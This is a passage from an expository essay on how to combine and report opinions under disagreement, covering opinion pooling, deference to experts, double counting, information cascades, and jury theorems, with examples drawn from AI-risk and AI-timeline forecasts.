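Ash did this with Violet's answer. For Adam and Beatrice, the same method gives 0.73, well above both averages, because Beatrice's 0.4 is only weak evidence that the tree is not an oak, while Adam's 0.8 is fairly strong evidence that it is.

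Under this rule, agreement can leave both people more confident than either was before. Suppose a doctor is 0.97 confident that she has the right dose of a drug, and an equally good colleague who calculated it separately is 0.96 confident of the same dose. Linear averaging would lower the first doctor's credence to 0.965, even though her colleague agrees with her. Multiplying the odds raises it above 0.998, because two good doctors are very unlikely to make the same mistake independently.

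Lewis repeats a starker example from Finney. Someone flips two coins out of sight, tells you that the first landed heads and tells another person that the second did. You each report a credence of 1/2 that both are heads. Once you hear each other's reports, you can both be certain that they are, because anyone who had been told "tails" would have reported 0.

These jumps in confidence depend on each person adding new information. Suppose three friends in Southern California each think there is a 0.8 chance of sun on Saturday because it is sunny there 80% of the time. Multiplying their odds would give 0.98, although none of them has looked at a forecast. Easwaran and colleagues correct for this by treating 0.8 as the neutral point, so that a report of 0.8 changes nothing.

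The choice of neutral point can matter more than the choice of rule. Suppose your impression is 50% and an equally reliable expert says 5%. Upco gives 5%, because it normally treats 50% as no evidence either way. But suppose you both started from a base rate of 5% and then looked for evidence separately. In that case she found nothing that changed her estimate, while you found strong evidence, and Upco corrected for the base rate gives 50%. In practice an expert has usually seen whatever persuaded you, so you can't often treat your evidence as separate from hers.

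Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, likewise hold that the choice between pooling rules depends on whether people's probabilities rest on shared or private information. Pettigrew and Weisberg's *Updating on the evidence of others* (2024) describes Upco as in effect adding the other person's evidence to your own, at least for opinions about objective chances. This is useful when you can't hear the evidence itself, but it counts the evidence twice if you already have it.

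Pettigrew and Weisberg (2025), in *Jeffrey Pooling*, give a further argument for multiplying odds. Suppose you are 40% confident that a candidate will win, and an equally well-informed columnist says 80%. You revise your credence, then adjust related opinions, such as whether the candidate's party will win a majority. Later you read another column about a different seat and do the same again. It shouldn't matter which column you read first. They prove that, among rules that meet four fairly natural conditions, only Upco, which multiplies odds, always gives the same final opinions in either order.

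One of the four conditions is that swapping the two people's credences doesn't change the result. The proof therefore covers equals but not a layperson consulting an expert. Upco can give an expert extra weight by raising her odds to a power, but you can then end up more confident than she is. If you start at 0.5 and count an expert's 0.8 double, for example, you end at 0.94. Averaging log-odds also raises each person's odds to a power, but the powers add up to 1, so the answer always falls between the highest and lowest credence.

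### Counting yourself as one among many

None of these rules determines how much weight to give yourself. Lewis would give you no more weight than any other equally reliable person, which is almost none compared with a large group of experts.

His argument starts from Adam and Beatrice, who have discussed the tree at length and still disagree. Oliver, who knows nothing about trees, hears their credences and knows the two are equally reliable. He has no reason to favour either, so he should settle on 0.6. Over thousands of such disagreements, he would make smaller errors by splitting the difference than by siding with Adam every time. Adam knows everything Oliver knows about their reliability, so Lewis concludes that Adam should move to 0.6 as well.

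Adam could object that he has seen the leaves and Oliver hasn't. Lewis answers that Adam's 0.8 already reflects how he interpreted the leaves. If he averages his estimate with Beatrice's and then raises the result because of the leaves, he counts his own reasoning twice.

This is a strong argument for treating the two alike, but it doesn't show that they should average their credences. Easwaran and colleagues point out that multiplying odds also treats both people equally, and under that rule Oliver should say 0.73. Lewis admits that straight averaging has technical problems and expects a better rule to give roughly the same results. Finney's coin example shows how badly a credence can sometimes summarise what a person knows. Weatherson's objection still applies too, because he denies that your evidence stops counting once you have made a judgment from it.

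The case for modesty is clearer when the other people know more than you do. An introductory economics course may give you what looks like a decisive argument against the minimum wage. You then learn that economists are divided over it. They all know the introductory argument, so they probably know something else that you don't. If you think you have evidence that the experts haven't seen, Lewis advises you to forecast how far their view would move if you showed it to them, and to adopt the view you forecast. Better still, you can show them the evidence and see how far their view moves.

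Lewis concedes that you need your own judgment to defer to experts, because you first have to decide who they are. In the early 1940s, experts on explosives would have said that far more powerful explosives weren't coming, while physicists on the Manhattan Project would have said they were. Most philosophers are atheists but most philosophers of religion are theists, perhaps because believers are more likely to choose that field. You have to decide how much to discount the specialists' opinion for that, and Lewis grants that making these decisions starts to look like answering the original question yourself.

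He still thinks modesty does better than the alternatives in such cases, because you can look for signs such as which group changes its mind after talking to the other. That seems right when one group has plainly learned more. But when the main dispute is over which group counts as expert, two equally modest people can choose different experts and end up about as far apart as they began.

### Letting the expert's view replace your reasons

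Some philosophers would have you defer more completely. Linda Zagzebski defends the preemption thesis, which says that the fact that an authority believes something should replace your other reasons on the question rather than add to them. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Epistemic Authority* quotes a further condition in her account, that your reason for adopting the authority's belief doesn't depend on what the belief is, so you would have had the same reason to believe the opposite if the authority had believed that.

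Preemption differs from even very strong modesty. Lewis compares a layperson to a sundial and an expert to an atomic clock, and says that once you have read the clock, the sundial adds effectively no information. He reaches that result by weighing the two, so a better sundial or a worse clock would change it. On Zagzebski's preemption view, once you have accepted someone as an authority, you no longer weigh your own reasons.

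Preemption faces an obvious difficulty when an authority says something outrageous. Jäger (2022), in *Epistemic Authority*, describes a doctor whose advice has always been sound but who one day tells you to take 4,000 pills a day. You should clearly stop treating her as an authority. Thomas Grundmann, who defends preemption, replies that you can still check an authority using reasons from outside the field. You might notice that other doctors disagree, that her reasoning contains a logical mistake, or that her claim conflicts with findings in other disciplines.

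Lackey raises a more serious version of the worry in *Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert* (2021). Some experts exploit the people who trust them. If victims let the expert's word replace their own reasons for thinking that something is wrong, they have little left with which to recognise the abuse. Lackey prefers that people treat experts as advisers, whose opinions are strong evidence but don't replace a person's other reasons.

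Grundmann's checks help if the victim can consult other authorities, but predators often prevent this. Lackey's view also keeps most of what makes preemption attractive, because weighing evidence can lead to complete deference. Easwaran and colleagues describe two people who share everything they know and agree on a credence. One then leaves and learns more while the other stays at home. When she returns, he should adopt her new credence because she has all his evidence and more, though he can still notice if what she says makes no sense.

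### What people do with advice

Psychologists use judge-advisor experiments to study how people combine opinions. A participant estimates something, sees another person's estimate and then gives a final answer. The weight of advice is how far the participant moves toward the advice, as a share of the distance between the first estimate and the advice. Someone who dates an event to 1800, hears 1850 and settles on 1815 has moved 15 years out of 50, a weight of 0.3.

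Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, asked people for the dates of historical events and found that participants gave their own opinions more weight than their advisers'. The researchers called this egocentric discounting. They explained it by saying that people can see the reasons for their own opinions but usually can't see the reasons for anyone else's. They also found that advisers lost a good reputation after bad advice more easily than they gained one after good advice.

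*A Meta-Analysis of the Weight of Advice in Decision-Making* (Bailey et al., 2022) puts the average weight people give to advice across many such experiments at about 39%. If the judge and adviser are equally reliable and the judge averages linearly, the weight should be 50%. So people do move toward the advice, but by less than Lewis would recommend even when the adviser is only their equal. However, the average covers both good and bad advisers, so it doesn't show how large a mistake any one person is making.

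In these experiments, people give a first estimate before they see the advice, but in ordinary life you often hear the experts first. Rader, Soll and Larrick (2015) compared the two orders in *Pushing Away From Representative Advice*. People who saw the advice before forming an opinion gave fewer answers close to the advice than people who wrote down their own estimate first and then revised it. Seeing the advice first made them look for reasons to adjust away from it.

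These results show that early advice can push your impression away from the expert's opinion as well as pull it closer. An impression formed after seeing the advice is therefore hard to correct, because you don't know which way the advice moved you. If Ash looks at Violet's paper first, she may work out a different answer than she would have otherwise. She can avoid this by writing her answer down before she looks.

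### Applying modesty to itself

Experts disagree about whether you should defer to people who disagree with you. Lewis believes that only a minority of epistemologists accept conciliatory views like his. If so, a modest person should apparently defer to the majority and become less modest. Philosophers call this the self-undermining objection.

Lewis would be modest about everything except the rules of modesty. He admits that this exception is inelegant, but adds that milder views have a similar problem. If you give disagreement only some weight, people may also disagree about how much weight to give it. That disagreement should change the weight, and you then have to apply the new weight to the same disagreement again.

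Elga proposed a similar exception for conciliationism. Christensen (2026), in *Thoroughly Modest Believing*, doubts that this exception fits with the reasons for being modest. Philosophers reach their views about rational belief by much the same kind of thinking as their other views, so it is hard to see why conciliationism should escape the doubts that apply to the rest.

Christensen considers a student, Modini, who makes no exception. She is studying Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about whether to take one box or two when a good predictor has already decided what to put in them. The arguments alone leave her 0.95 confident that she should take two. Then she learns that a little over 70% of decision theorists agree and more than 20% would take only one, and her confidence falls to 0.75.

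Modini has also become confident that beliefs should be modest in this way. But she meets some older students who insist that a rational person relies on their own mind and ignores evidence of their fallibility. She has good reason to think they understand rationality better than she does, so she defers to them and comes to doubt modesty. Yet she keeps forming her beliefs modestly, even though she now thinks this is probably irrational.

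Many philosophers think that this can't be reasonable. Modini could answer that she cares more about being right than about being rational. She has evidence that her unaided opinions on hard questions are often wrong, so she expects modest beliefs to be more accurate, even if they are irrational. Christensen defended an answer of this kind in 2022. The 2026 paper argues that an appeal to accuracy can't succeed as a defence, but that Modini doesn't need one, because it can sometimes be rational to believe in a way you think is irrational.

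*Six Roles for Inclination* gives a different reply to the self-undermining objection. The objection treats many experts' rejection of conciliationism as a reason against it, which is an argument from popularity. Philosophers don't accept such arguments elsewhere. For example, nobody would publish a paper that defended a theory of free will by pointing out that most philosophers hold it. Barnett's explanation is that a philosophical argument is meant to change your impression, which the bare fact of disagreement can't do. A conciliationist can therefore grant that the objection may be sound, become less confident that conciliationism is true, and still hold it as a philosophical view.

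This defence of conciliationism works well in a seminar, where people argue for their impressions. It is less useful to Modini, who has to decide what to believe about Newcomb's problem. Her impression still favours modesty, but her all-things-considered belief may not, so she needs a further reason to keep her credence at 0.75 instead of going back to 0.95.

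## Which of the two to report

Suppose Modini keeps her credence at 0.75. She should use that figure when she bets, but a friend who asks what she thinks of Newcomb's problem learns little from it, because it mostly reflects a survey of decision theorists that he can read himself. He would learn from her 0.95 how the arguments look to one more person who has studied them. If he has read the survey and then adjusts toward her 0.75, he counts the same decision theorists twice.

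### Double counting

Double counting means giving one person's judgment extra weight because someone else's report already includes it. Lewis illustrates this by adding a third person, Charlie, to the disagreement about the oak. Adam's impression is 0.8 and Beatrice's and Charlie's are both 0.4, so the average is 0.53. Suppose Beatrice talks to Adam first and moves to 0.6, while Adam stays at 0.8. Charlie then hears 0.8 and 0.6, averages them with his own 0.4 and gets 0.60. Half of Beatrice's new figure comes from Adam, so Charlie has taken, in Lewis's phrase, one and a half helpings of Adam's credence.

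The error persists as more people join. Suppose seven more people arrive one at a time, each with an impression of 0.4, and each averages it with everyone else's current figure. The fourth person averages 0.8, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4, and also gets 0.6. So does everyone after that. Nine of the ten people now think, on their own reasoning, that the tree probably isn't an oak, and the average impression is 0.44. Yet nine of them say 0.6 and Adam says 0.8, so a newcomer would think they all favoured an oak.

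*EA Concepts*, a draft glossary entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives an example in which Aaron and Max are equally good at forecasting the weather. Aaron's impression is that there is a 60% chance of rain, and Max's is 80%. Aaron shares his impression first, and Max moves to 70%. Then Aaron asks Max for his view, hears 70% and moves to 65%. Both averaged their own impression with the number they heard, but they reached different answers because Max's 70% already included Aaron's impression.

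Aaron could correct for the double counting if he knew that Max had reached 70% by averaging his own estimate with Aaron's 60%, since Max must then have started at 80%. In a larger group, though, people rarely know who has already talked to whom, and Lewis thinks it is close to impossible to work out the double counting from everyone's final views.

It can also happen when everyone behaves sensibly. Suppose a patient asks two doctors whether she needs an operation. Each doctor is right 80% of the time, and before asking, she thinks she is as likely to need it as not. If they examine her separately and both say yes, the odds are 16 to 1 that she needs it, a probability of 94%. But suppose the second doctor reads the first one's notes, privately disagrees, and says yes because the first doctor has more experience. The second doctor may be right to defer, but the patient doesn't learn that he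 disagreed, which she would have wanted to know.

### How an information cascade starts

Double counting is a mistake by the person who combines the reports, but an information cascade, like the one among the diners choosing a restaurant, can start even when nobody makes a mistake. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change in Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) describes cascades in which each person does best to copy the one before.

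Suppose people take turns saying whether a new drug works. Before any trials, the drug is as likely to work as not. Each person has run a small private trial that gives the right answer 70% of the time. They hear the earlier answers but don't see the trial results behind them. Anyone who finds the evidence evenly balanced goes by their own trial.

The first person's trial indicates that the drug works. Her odds are 7 to 3, so her credence is 0.7 and she answers yes. Everyone can infer her trial's result from her answer.

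The second person's trial also comes out yes, which multiplies the odds by 7/3 again and gives 49 to 9, a credence of about 0.84, so he answers yes. If his trial had come out no, the two trials would have cancelled out, and he would have gone by his own and answered no. Everyone can therefore tell his trial's result from his answer too.

The third person's trial is negative. She knows there have been two positive trials, so her odds are 49/9 × 3/7, or 7 to 3. Her credence that the drug works is still 0.7, and she answers yes. If her trial had been positive, her credence would have been about 0.93 and her answer the same, so nobody can learn anything about her trial from her answer.

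The fourth person therefore knows only what the third person knew before looking at her own trial, so he also answers yes, whatever the result of his own trial. So does everyone after him. A hundred people may agree on the basis of evidence from only two trials.

Those two trials are both wrong 9% of the time and both right 49% of the time. When they conflict, the third person is in the same position as the first, and the process begins again with the next two people. In a long enough line, the group therefore settles on the wrong answer about 16% of the time (9/58), however many people have run trials.

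Anderson and Holt (1997) tested this in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*. Participants each privately saw one ball drawn from an urn, then guessed in turn which of two urns it came from. The ball pointed to the right urn two-thirds of the time, and participants earned money for guessing correctly. In the main version, earlier guesses favoured one urn strongly enough for a cascade in 56 rounds, and a cascade formed in 41 of them (73%). Most people followed the others when they had good reason to, but the experiment was much simpler than ordinary life because participants knew how reliable everybody's evidence was and who had guessed before whom.

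### Stopping a cascade

Now suppose the third person says, "My own trial was negative, but I think the drug probably works." Her answer is the same as before, but the fourth person now knows of two positive trials and a negative one. If his trial is also negative, the evidence is evenly balanced, so he goes by his own result and answers no. His answer is informative again because it depends on his own trial. Nobody had to act against their better judgment, because the third person reported her impression but still based her answer on her all-things-considered belief.

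The same arithmetic makes such agreement fragile. Bikhchandani and colleagues wanted to explain why a little new public information can suddenly change a whole population's behaviour. In the drug example, even after a hundred people have said yes, one published negative trial is enough to make the next person's own result matter.

An exact credence can sometimes let others work out the separate impression behind it. If the third person had said "0.7" instead of "yes", the fourth could have worked out that her trial was negative, because a positive one would have taken her to 0.93. Cascades of this kind depend on reports that are too coarse to show what each person added. But the fourth person can work this out only because he knows the order in which people spoke, how reliable their trials were and how they combined the results. Charlie knew none of this about Beatrice, so he drew the wrong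 conclusion from her 0.6, even though it was exact.

### Four ways to report

The simplest rule, Lewis's, is to publish your impression and usually keep the all-things-considered figure to yourself. Beatrice then says 0.4 whether or not she has talked to Adam, so Charlie gets the right average. But someone who asks only Beatrice and takes 0.4 as her best estimate gets a worse answer than she could have given.

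She could instead report both numbers: "0.4 judging for myself, 0.6 after talking to Adam." Charlie can use the first and a passer-by the second. Charlie can also see from the gap how seriously she takes Adam's opinion. This takes only a few more words, but it works only if people repeat both numbers with their labels. Listeners may also wonder which one she really believes.

A more exact method is to report a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of your evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. The third person in the drug example could say that her result was 7/3 times as likely if the drug didn't work as if it did. Unlike an impression, a likelihood ratio leaves out the starting point. Suppose two people both start from a base rate of 5%, and each finds separate evidence that takes them to 50%. Averaging their impressions gives 50%. But each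 piece of evidence multiplies the odds by 19, so someone who has both should move from odds of 1:19 to 19:1, or 95%.

But if those two people had read the same article, the right answer would still be 50%, so a likelihood ratio is useful only with some description of the evidence behind it. Likelihood ratios suit medical tests and small trials, where someone has measured how often the test is wrong. But few people could say how much of their view about AI comes from their starting point and how much from evidence.

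The last method is to name the people you are deferring to, as Clarke recommended in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you’re deferring to* (2022). An AI timeline is an estimate of how long it will be until AI has some very large effect on the world. Clarke suspected that few of the people who quoted timelines had worked out their own, and that people treated each other's figures as independent when they all came from the same ten or so people. That would make the community too sure of its estimates. It would also let people defer badly without noticing, since nobody asked how they were deferring.

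Clarke suggested some things to say instead. You might say that you put your own numbers into somebody else's model after half an hour's thought and haven't checked its assumptions. You might say that you are just following one researcher because she seems to have thought about the question most. Or you might say that you have no view of your own and don't know whom to follow.

One reader who replied had seen the problem in 2018, when more than a dozen people told the reader that AI would soon pass a certain threshold. When asked why, they said that many smart people they trusted were saying so. Some of those trusted people had heard it from others and from Demis Hassabis, the head of the AI company DeepMind. The prediction came true about a year later, so deferring to Hassabis worked out well. But anyone who counted a dozen people's agreement as a dozen separate pieces of evidence would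 have been just as confident if Hassabis had been wrong.

Unlike giving an impression alone, naming your sources is possible even if you have no impression worth reporting. It also lets the listener group people who share a source. But it relies on people knowing when they are deferring. Another reader pointed out that if someone you respect gives you technical reasons for a short timeline, you may think the reasons persuaded you when you were trusting the person. The reasons may also have been selected before they reached you. You would then report an impression as your own when it is largely theirs.

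### What a forecaster, an adviser and a decision-maker should say

A forecaster whose figure will be averaged with others should give her independent impression and say whose work it draws on. The person doing the averaging can then decide how far to discount forecasters who relied on the same sources. This doesn't apply if the forecaster is scored on accuracy, as in a tournament, because she then has good reason to submit her all-things-considered figure. The organisers have to get her impression some other way, such as by asking for it before she sees anyone else's forecast.

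An adviser should usually give both. A client who consults nobody else needs the all-things-considered belief, since it is the adviser's best estimate, but one who is consulting several people needs the impression. The adviser often doesn't know whether the client will consult anyone else, and the client may not have decided yet. If the second doctor had said, "I wouldn't have recommended surgery myself, but I'd trust my colleague on this," the patient could have gone home with the right recommendation and a reason to seek a third opinion.

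A decision-maker needs other people's independent impressions but should act on an all-things-considered belief. She should collect the impressions before giving her own view, because her staff are likely to move toward it. When she announces her decision, she should say that it already takes their opinions into account. Otherwise, people elsewhere will treat it as new evidence for what her advisers told her.

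The same person can have more than one of these roles. Lewis quotes the economist Scott Sumner, who tries to reach conclusions about economic models independently of the consensus. Sumner sees this as the work of a "worker ant" who nudges the profession toward the truth. But he also thinks that an economist who became dictator should adopt the policy the consensus supports. His published arguments are useful to other economists because they don't just repeat what those economists already think.

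People seldom follow any of these rules. A reader of *EA Concepts* said that almost everyone agrees it is good to share impressions first, but hardly anyone does it. The draft's writer suggested interrupting a conversation with a stock phrase, such as "let's both give our impressions before we update." That is probably more realistic than expecting people to remember later what they first thought.

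### Hinton's two figures

In one of the best-known examples, Geoffrey Hinton gave both numbers in a question-and-answer session with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, posted on 27 June 2024. He said he actually thought the existential threat from AI was more than 50%, but added, "I don't say that because there are other people who think it's less." He said a plausible figure, taking into account the opinions of everybody he knew, was something like 10 to 20%.

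The higher figure is probably his impression and the lower one his all-things-considered belief, since he explained that the lower figure allows for other people's opinions. But he introduced the higher figure as what he "actually" thought, and he may have avoided stating it because others disagreed, without changing his mind. In that case, he still believed the risk was above 50% and gave 10 to 20% because it was easier to defend in public.

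Most people who later quoted him gave only one of the two figures. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a web page for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superhuman AI would kill everyone, quotes him as putting the risk above 50%. It describes this as one of his personal estimates, which is fair, but leaves out the figure he reached after considering other people's views. It lists his estimate beside others, including Yoshua Bengio's 20% and Dan Hendrycks's more than 80%, without saying which ones take other people's views into account.

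The press mostly reported the lower figure. The Guardian's *‘Godfather of AI’ shortens odds of the technology wiping out humanity* (2024) reported in December that Hinton put the chance of human extinction within three decades at 10% to 20%. The headline presented this as a rise in his estimate, although he had given the same range in June, along with a much higher number. TechSpot quoted him as putting the chance of an AI takeover at 10% to 20% and calling that "just a wild guess."

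The lower figure was still in use in September 2026, after Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) cited Hinton's 10 to 20% and other prominent people's estimates as a sign that Hubinger was not alone. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) quoted Hinton telling the BBC that a 10% risk "seems a not unreasonable estimate."

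If Hinton's range of 10 to 20% reflects the opinions of everybody he knows, it is weak support for the other estimates in such a list, because some of the people who gave those estimates may have influenced his. His figure of more than 50% would be better evidence there, since it shows what one very well-informed person concluded from the arguments. A minister hearing only from Hinton would want the 10 to 20%. The campaigners and the journalists each chose a figure that has a proper use, but neither told readers which kind of figure it was.

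(The figures also don't all measure the same thing. Hinton has spoken at different times of an existential threat, a takeover and extinction within 30 years, and the last of these should be the least likely of the three.)

Hinton gave both numbers, as the two-number rule requires, but people who quoted him left one out. Someone as famous as he is should expect people to repeat whichever number suits them, so he has to consider how each would be understood alone. Lewis's advice to publish the impression works among people who know what an impression is and plan to combine it with others. Newspaper readers will usually take a lone figure to be the speaker's best estimate, so the all-things-considered figure is safer to give them.

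### Whom people follow on AI timelines

Clarke also tried to find out how much people deferred. Clarke and McCaffary's *Deference on AI timelines* (2023) reports an October 2022 survey in which 91 users of the Effective Altruism Forum and the related forum LessWrong ranked the three people they deferred to most on the subject.

The two most common answers, each at least twice as common as any of the rest, were the respondent's own impression and Ajeya Cotra, whose long report forecast AI progress by comparing the computing power needed to train AI with estimates based on biology. The next most common were Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky, who are also prominent writers on AI. Giving more points to a first choice than to a third changed the order somewhat but not the general picture. Clarke and McCaffary grouped Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano together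 because their views rested on similar assumptions or arguments, so someone who followed all three had fewer than three independent sources.

This supports Clarke's suspicion that a few people had a great deal of influence, but not the suspicion that hardly anybody had a view of their own. The survey can't settle the second point. It was open to anyone, and one reader thought people with their own views might have been keener to respond because having one is admired. Respondents also had to decide for themselves how much thought turns a borrowed view into an independent impression. The same reader suspected that some of the less popular choices were themselves deferring to the most popular ones, which would mean there was more deference than the answers showed.

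The results are now mainly of historical interest, because the people at the top have changed their minds about whom to trust. Cotra has since written that she defers heavily on timelines to Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, and to engineers there and at METR, who have similar conceptual knowledge to hers and much more practical experience with advanced AI. Someone who still defers to Cotra is therefore indirectly deferring to Greenblatt, and would count his view twice by averaging the two.

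In a 2026 forum comment, Greenblatt gave a 25% chance that AI would fully automate AI research and development in less than two and a half years, and a 50% chance that it would do so in less than five. He added in a footnote that he usually states probabilities somewhat closer to what he believed before deferring to others, to avoid "deference cascades." Deferring made his median a little later and his distribution a little wider, but it also raised his probability for very short timelines. His medians before and after deferring would not have shown that increase.

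His published figures fall somewhere between his independent impression and his all-things-considered belief, and a reader can't tell exactly where. He says the two are hard to separate completely, because he formed his views by talking to many different people. This does little harm here, since he also says the gap between them is small. It would be more of a problem for someone like Hinton, whose two figures are far apart.

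When several people publish a forecast together, it may also be unclear whose view the number represents. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, is set in the year that was Kokotajlo's median when he and his co-authors began writing. By the time they finished, his median had moved to 2028, and co-author Eli Lifland's was about 2031. One of the co-authors later explained that the scenario was meant to represent Kokotajlo's view, not a blend of everyone's, and that the others had found 2027 plausible enough to help. That is a reasonable way to write a scenario, but it would have been a mistake to count each co-author as separately predicting 2027.

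The timelines forecast that accompanied the scenario gave the results of two models alongside what it called an all-things-considered forecast, which adjusted for factors the models left out. This is useful, but it differs from the distinction between an impression and an all-things-considered belief. A forecaster who corrects a model for a possible war or chip shortage using only their own judgment is still reporting an impression. To avoid double counting, a reader would need to know what each forecaster concluded after making those corrections but before giving any weight to what other forecasters thought.

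## Group accuracy when members vote or forecast on their impressions

Impressions are useful to groups that vote, as well as to people who combine forecasts. Ash's logic team scores a point whenever at least three of its five members give the right answer, and she can sometimes help most by voting for the answer she thinks is probably wrong. The explanation begins with a jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet proved in 1785.

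### Condorcet's jury theorem

Condorcet's jury theorem covers a group that chooses between two answers by majority vote. It assumes that each member is more likely than not to be right and that their votes are independent, so learning that one member voted correctly doesn't change the probability that another did. Under these assumptions, larger groups are more likely to be right than smaller ones, and the probability approaches 1 as the group grows.

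If there are n members, n is odd and each is right with probability p, the majority is right with probability:

Σ C(n, k) pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k greater than n/2

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k members out of n. If each member is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 65% of the time in a group of three and about 98% of the time in a group of 101. If members do worse than chance, the majority is less accurate than a single member. When each is right 40% of the time, the majority in a group of 101 is right about 2% of the time.

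Real groups rarely meet the independence assumption, even when members don't copy each other, because some questions mislead almost everybody. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) analyses 6,608 people in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting study. Three forecasters were all wrong about the same question 2.7 times as often as three independent forecasters of the same accuracy would have been.

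Even a modest correlation between advisers makes their unanimous answers much less reliable. Fourteen independent advisers who are each right 70% of the time will all be wrong about once in 20 million questions. A correlation of 0.2 between them raised that rate to about once in 2,000 in a simulation from *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026).

### Why Ash should vote for the less likely answer

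In *Six Roles for Inclination*, Barnett supposes that Violet is right 90% of the time, that Ash and the other three are each right 75% of the time, and that their errors are independent. If everyone votes on their own impression and Violet is right, the team needs at least two of the other four to be right, which happens 95% of the time. When she is wrong, it needs at least three of them, which happens 74% of the time. The team is therefore right about 93% of the time (0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.74), compared with 90% if everyone copies Violet.

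Ash got p and has seen that Violet got not-p. Ash may still have reason to vote for p, even though she thinks Violet is probably right. Her vote changes the result only if the other four split two-two, so she should ask which answer is more likely to be right in that case. In a tie, two of her teammates also got p, so three people reached p independently and only Violet and one other reached not-p.

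Suppose Violet is right 85% of the time. After seeing Violet's answer, Ash has a credence of about 0.35 in p. If Ash also learned that the other three had split two to one in favour of p, her credence would rise to about 0.61. She doesn't know how they split, but her vote affects the result only if they split that way, so she can vote as if they did. The team is right about 92% of the time if Ash always votes on her impression, 90% if she alone copies Violet and 85% if everyone does.

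Barnett's own figure of 90% for Violet is exactly the point at which Ash has no reason to prefer either vote. In a tie, Violet's answer and the other vote for not-p together carry as much weight as the three impressions in favour of p. The team is right 93% of the time whether or not Ash copies Violet. Only one teammate can copy her without lowering the team's accuracy; it drops to 90% if a second does, because Violet's answer then always gets three votes.

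Sometimes everyone should copy the best member. If Violet were right 99% of the time and the others 60%, a team that voted on impressions would be right only 82% of the time. Barnett adds that the others' votes can't correct Violet if she fails only on advanced problems that nobody else can solve either, but they help if her mistakes are slips that could happen on any problem.

### Larger teams and weighted votes

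In *Wise Groups and Humble Persons*, Mattias Skipper imagines a game show between two teams of 99. On each team, the captain answers first and the other members see that answer before they vote. Members of one team trust their captain more than themselves, so they all copy the captain, while members of the other team ignore what anyone else thinks.

If the captains are right 80% of the time and the other players 60%, the stubborn team is right about 98% of the time and the deferential team 80%. Yet the deferential players are more reasonable as individuals, since each is right to trust the captain. If the captains are right 90% of the time and the others 55%, the deferential team does better, being right 90% of the time while the stubborn team is right about 86%.

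That second result depends on everyone having one vote. Multiplying everyone's odds together, as Upco does, would in effect give the captain about 11 votes, because the log-odds of 90% are about 11 times those of 55%. With 11 votes for the captain and one for each of the others, the team would be right about 93% of the time, which is better than either team does. So when a group knows how reliable its members are, it can usually do better by collecting everyone's impressions and weighting them than by asking people to defer before they vote. Skipper's problem remains in groups that must count votes equally or don't know whom to weight more heavily.

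### Which testimony to set aside

Skipper's solution is for members to base their beliefs on the evidence, including the captain's answer, but to vote for the answer they would give without other people's influence. This needs some refinement, because members would be wrong to set aside all testimony when they vote.

Suppose each member has their own reliable adviser, who has no vote. The members should listen to these advisers, because following them makes every vote more accurate and leaves the votes independent. But if all the members share one outside adviser, following that adviser is no better for the group than copying the captain. Setting aside the opinions of fellow voters is therefore not enough to keep the votes independent.

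A group can become less accurate if its members set aside every opinion that makes their votes less independent. Skipper imagines 100 voters who are each right 55% of the time. They are divided into pairs, and each pair shares an adviser who is right 90% of the time. If the voters ignore the advisers, the group is right about 82% of the time. If they follow the advisers, both voters in each pair vote the same way, so there are in effect only 50 independent votes. But each of those votes is right 90% of the time, so the group is right more than 99.9% of the time.

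Skipper concludes that voters should set testimony aside only when following it would reduce the group's accuracy more, by making votes less independent, than it would increase it by making individual votes better. In a 99-member team whose ordinary members are right 55% of the time, they should all follow the captain if the captain is right more than about 86% of the time, and otherwise ignore the captain. If the captain is right 80% of the time, members should follow only if they are right less than about 54% of the time on their own.

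This rule can require something other than an independent impression in Aird's sense, because the paired voters should use their adviser's opinion on the question they are voting on. The rule is also hard to apply, as Skipper admits, because people seldom know these percentages or how far their errors overlap, but people can tell from it what they would need to estimate.

### Juries and alarms

A group that decides by unanimity has another reason to ask for impressions. Skipper and Steglich-Petersen, in *When Conciliation Frustrates the Epistemic Priorities of Groups*, point out that a group may care more about avoiding one kind of error than another, and may choose its voting rule accordingly. A criminal jury must be unanimous to convict, because convicting an innocent person is worse than acquitting a guilty one. An anti-terror unit might respond to a threat if even one member thinks it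 is real.

Deference within the group can defeat the purpose of such rules. Suppose nine jurors are each right 80% of the time, whether the defendant is guilty or innocent, and their errors are independent. If they vote on their impressions, they will all vote to convict an innocent defendant about once in two million trials. If they instead compare views first and each adopts the majority's, they will always be unanimous, and they will convict an innocent defendant whenever at least five of them start out wrong, which is about once in 50 trials.

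(Voting on impressions has a price, since these jurors would also convict only 13% of guilty defendants. But a society that requires unanimity has chosen to accept some of that cost.)

Similarly, if the one member of the anti-terror unit who sees a threat defers to eight colleagues who don't, the unit never raises the alarm. She may be right to think there is probably no threat, but the unit needs to know that her own impression was that there is one. The people in the smoke-filled room failed in much the same way.

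This calculation leaves out the reasons real jurors give each other. A juror who changes her mind because someone points out a hole in the alibi should vote on her new impression.

### Expert consensus

The same reasoning affects how much a layperson can learn from experts who agree. Skipper cites the philosopher Finnur Dellsén's argument that experts should have some autonomy from each other, because a consensus is more likely to be correct when the experts judged for themselves.

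Suppose ten experts each have a 70% chance of being right about a question with two equally likely answers. If all ten reach the same answer independently, the odds that it is correct are about 4,800 to 1. If nine of them copied the tenth, the odds are only 7 to 3. But ten independent experts would all be right only about 3% of the time. Independence therefore makes a consensus stronger evidence but also less common. People who take any disagreement among experts as a sign that nobody knows may then learn less from independent experts than they should.

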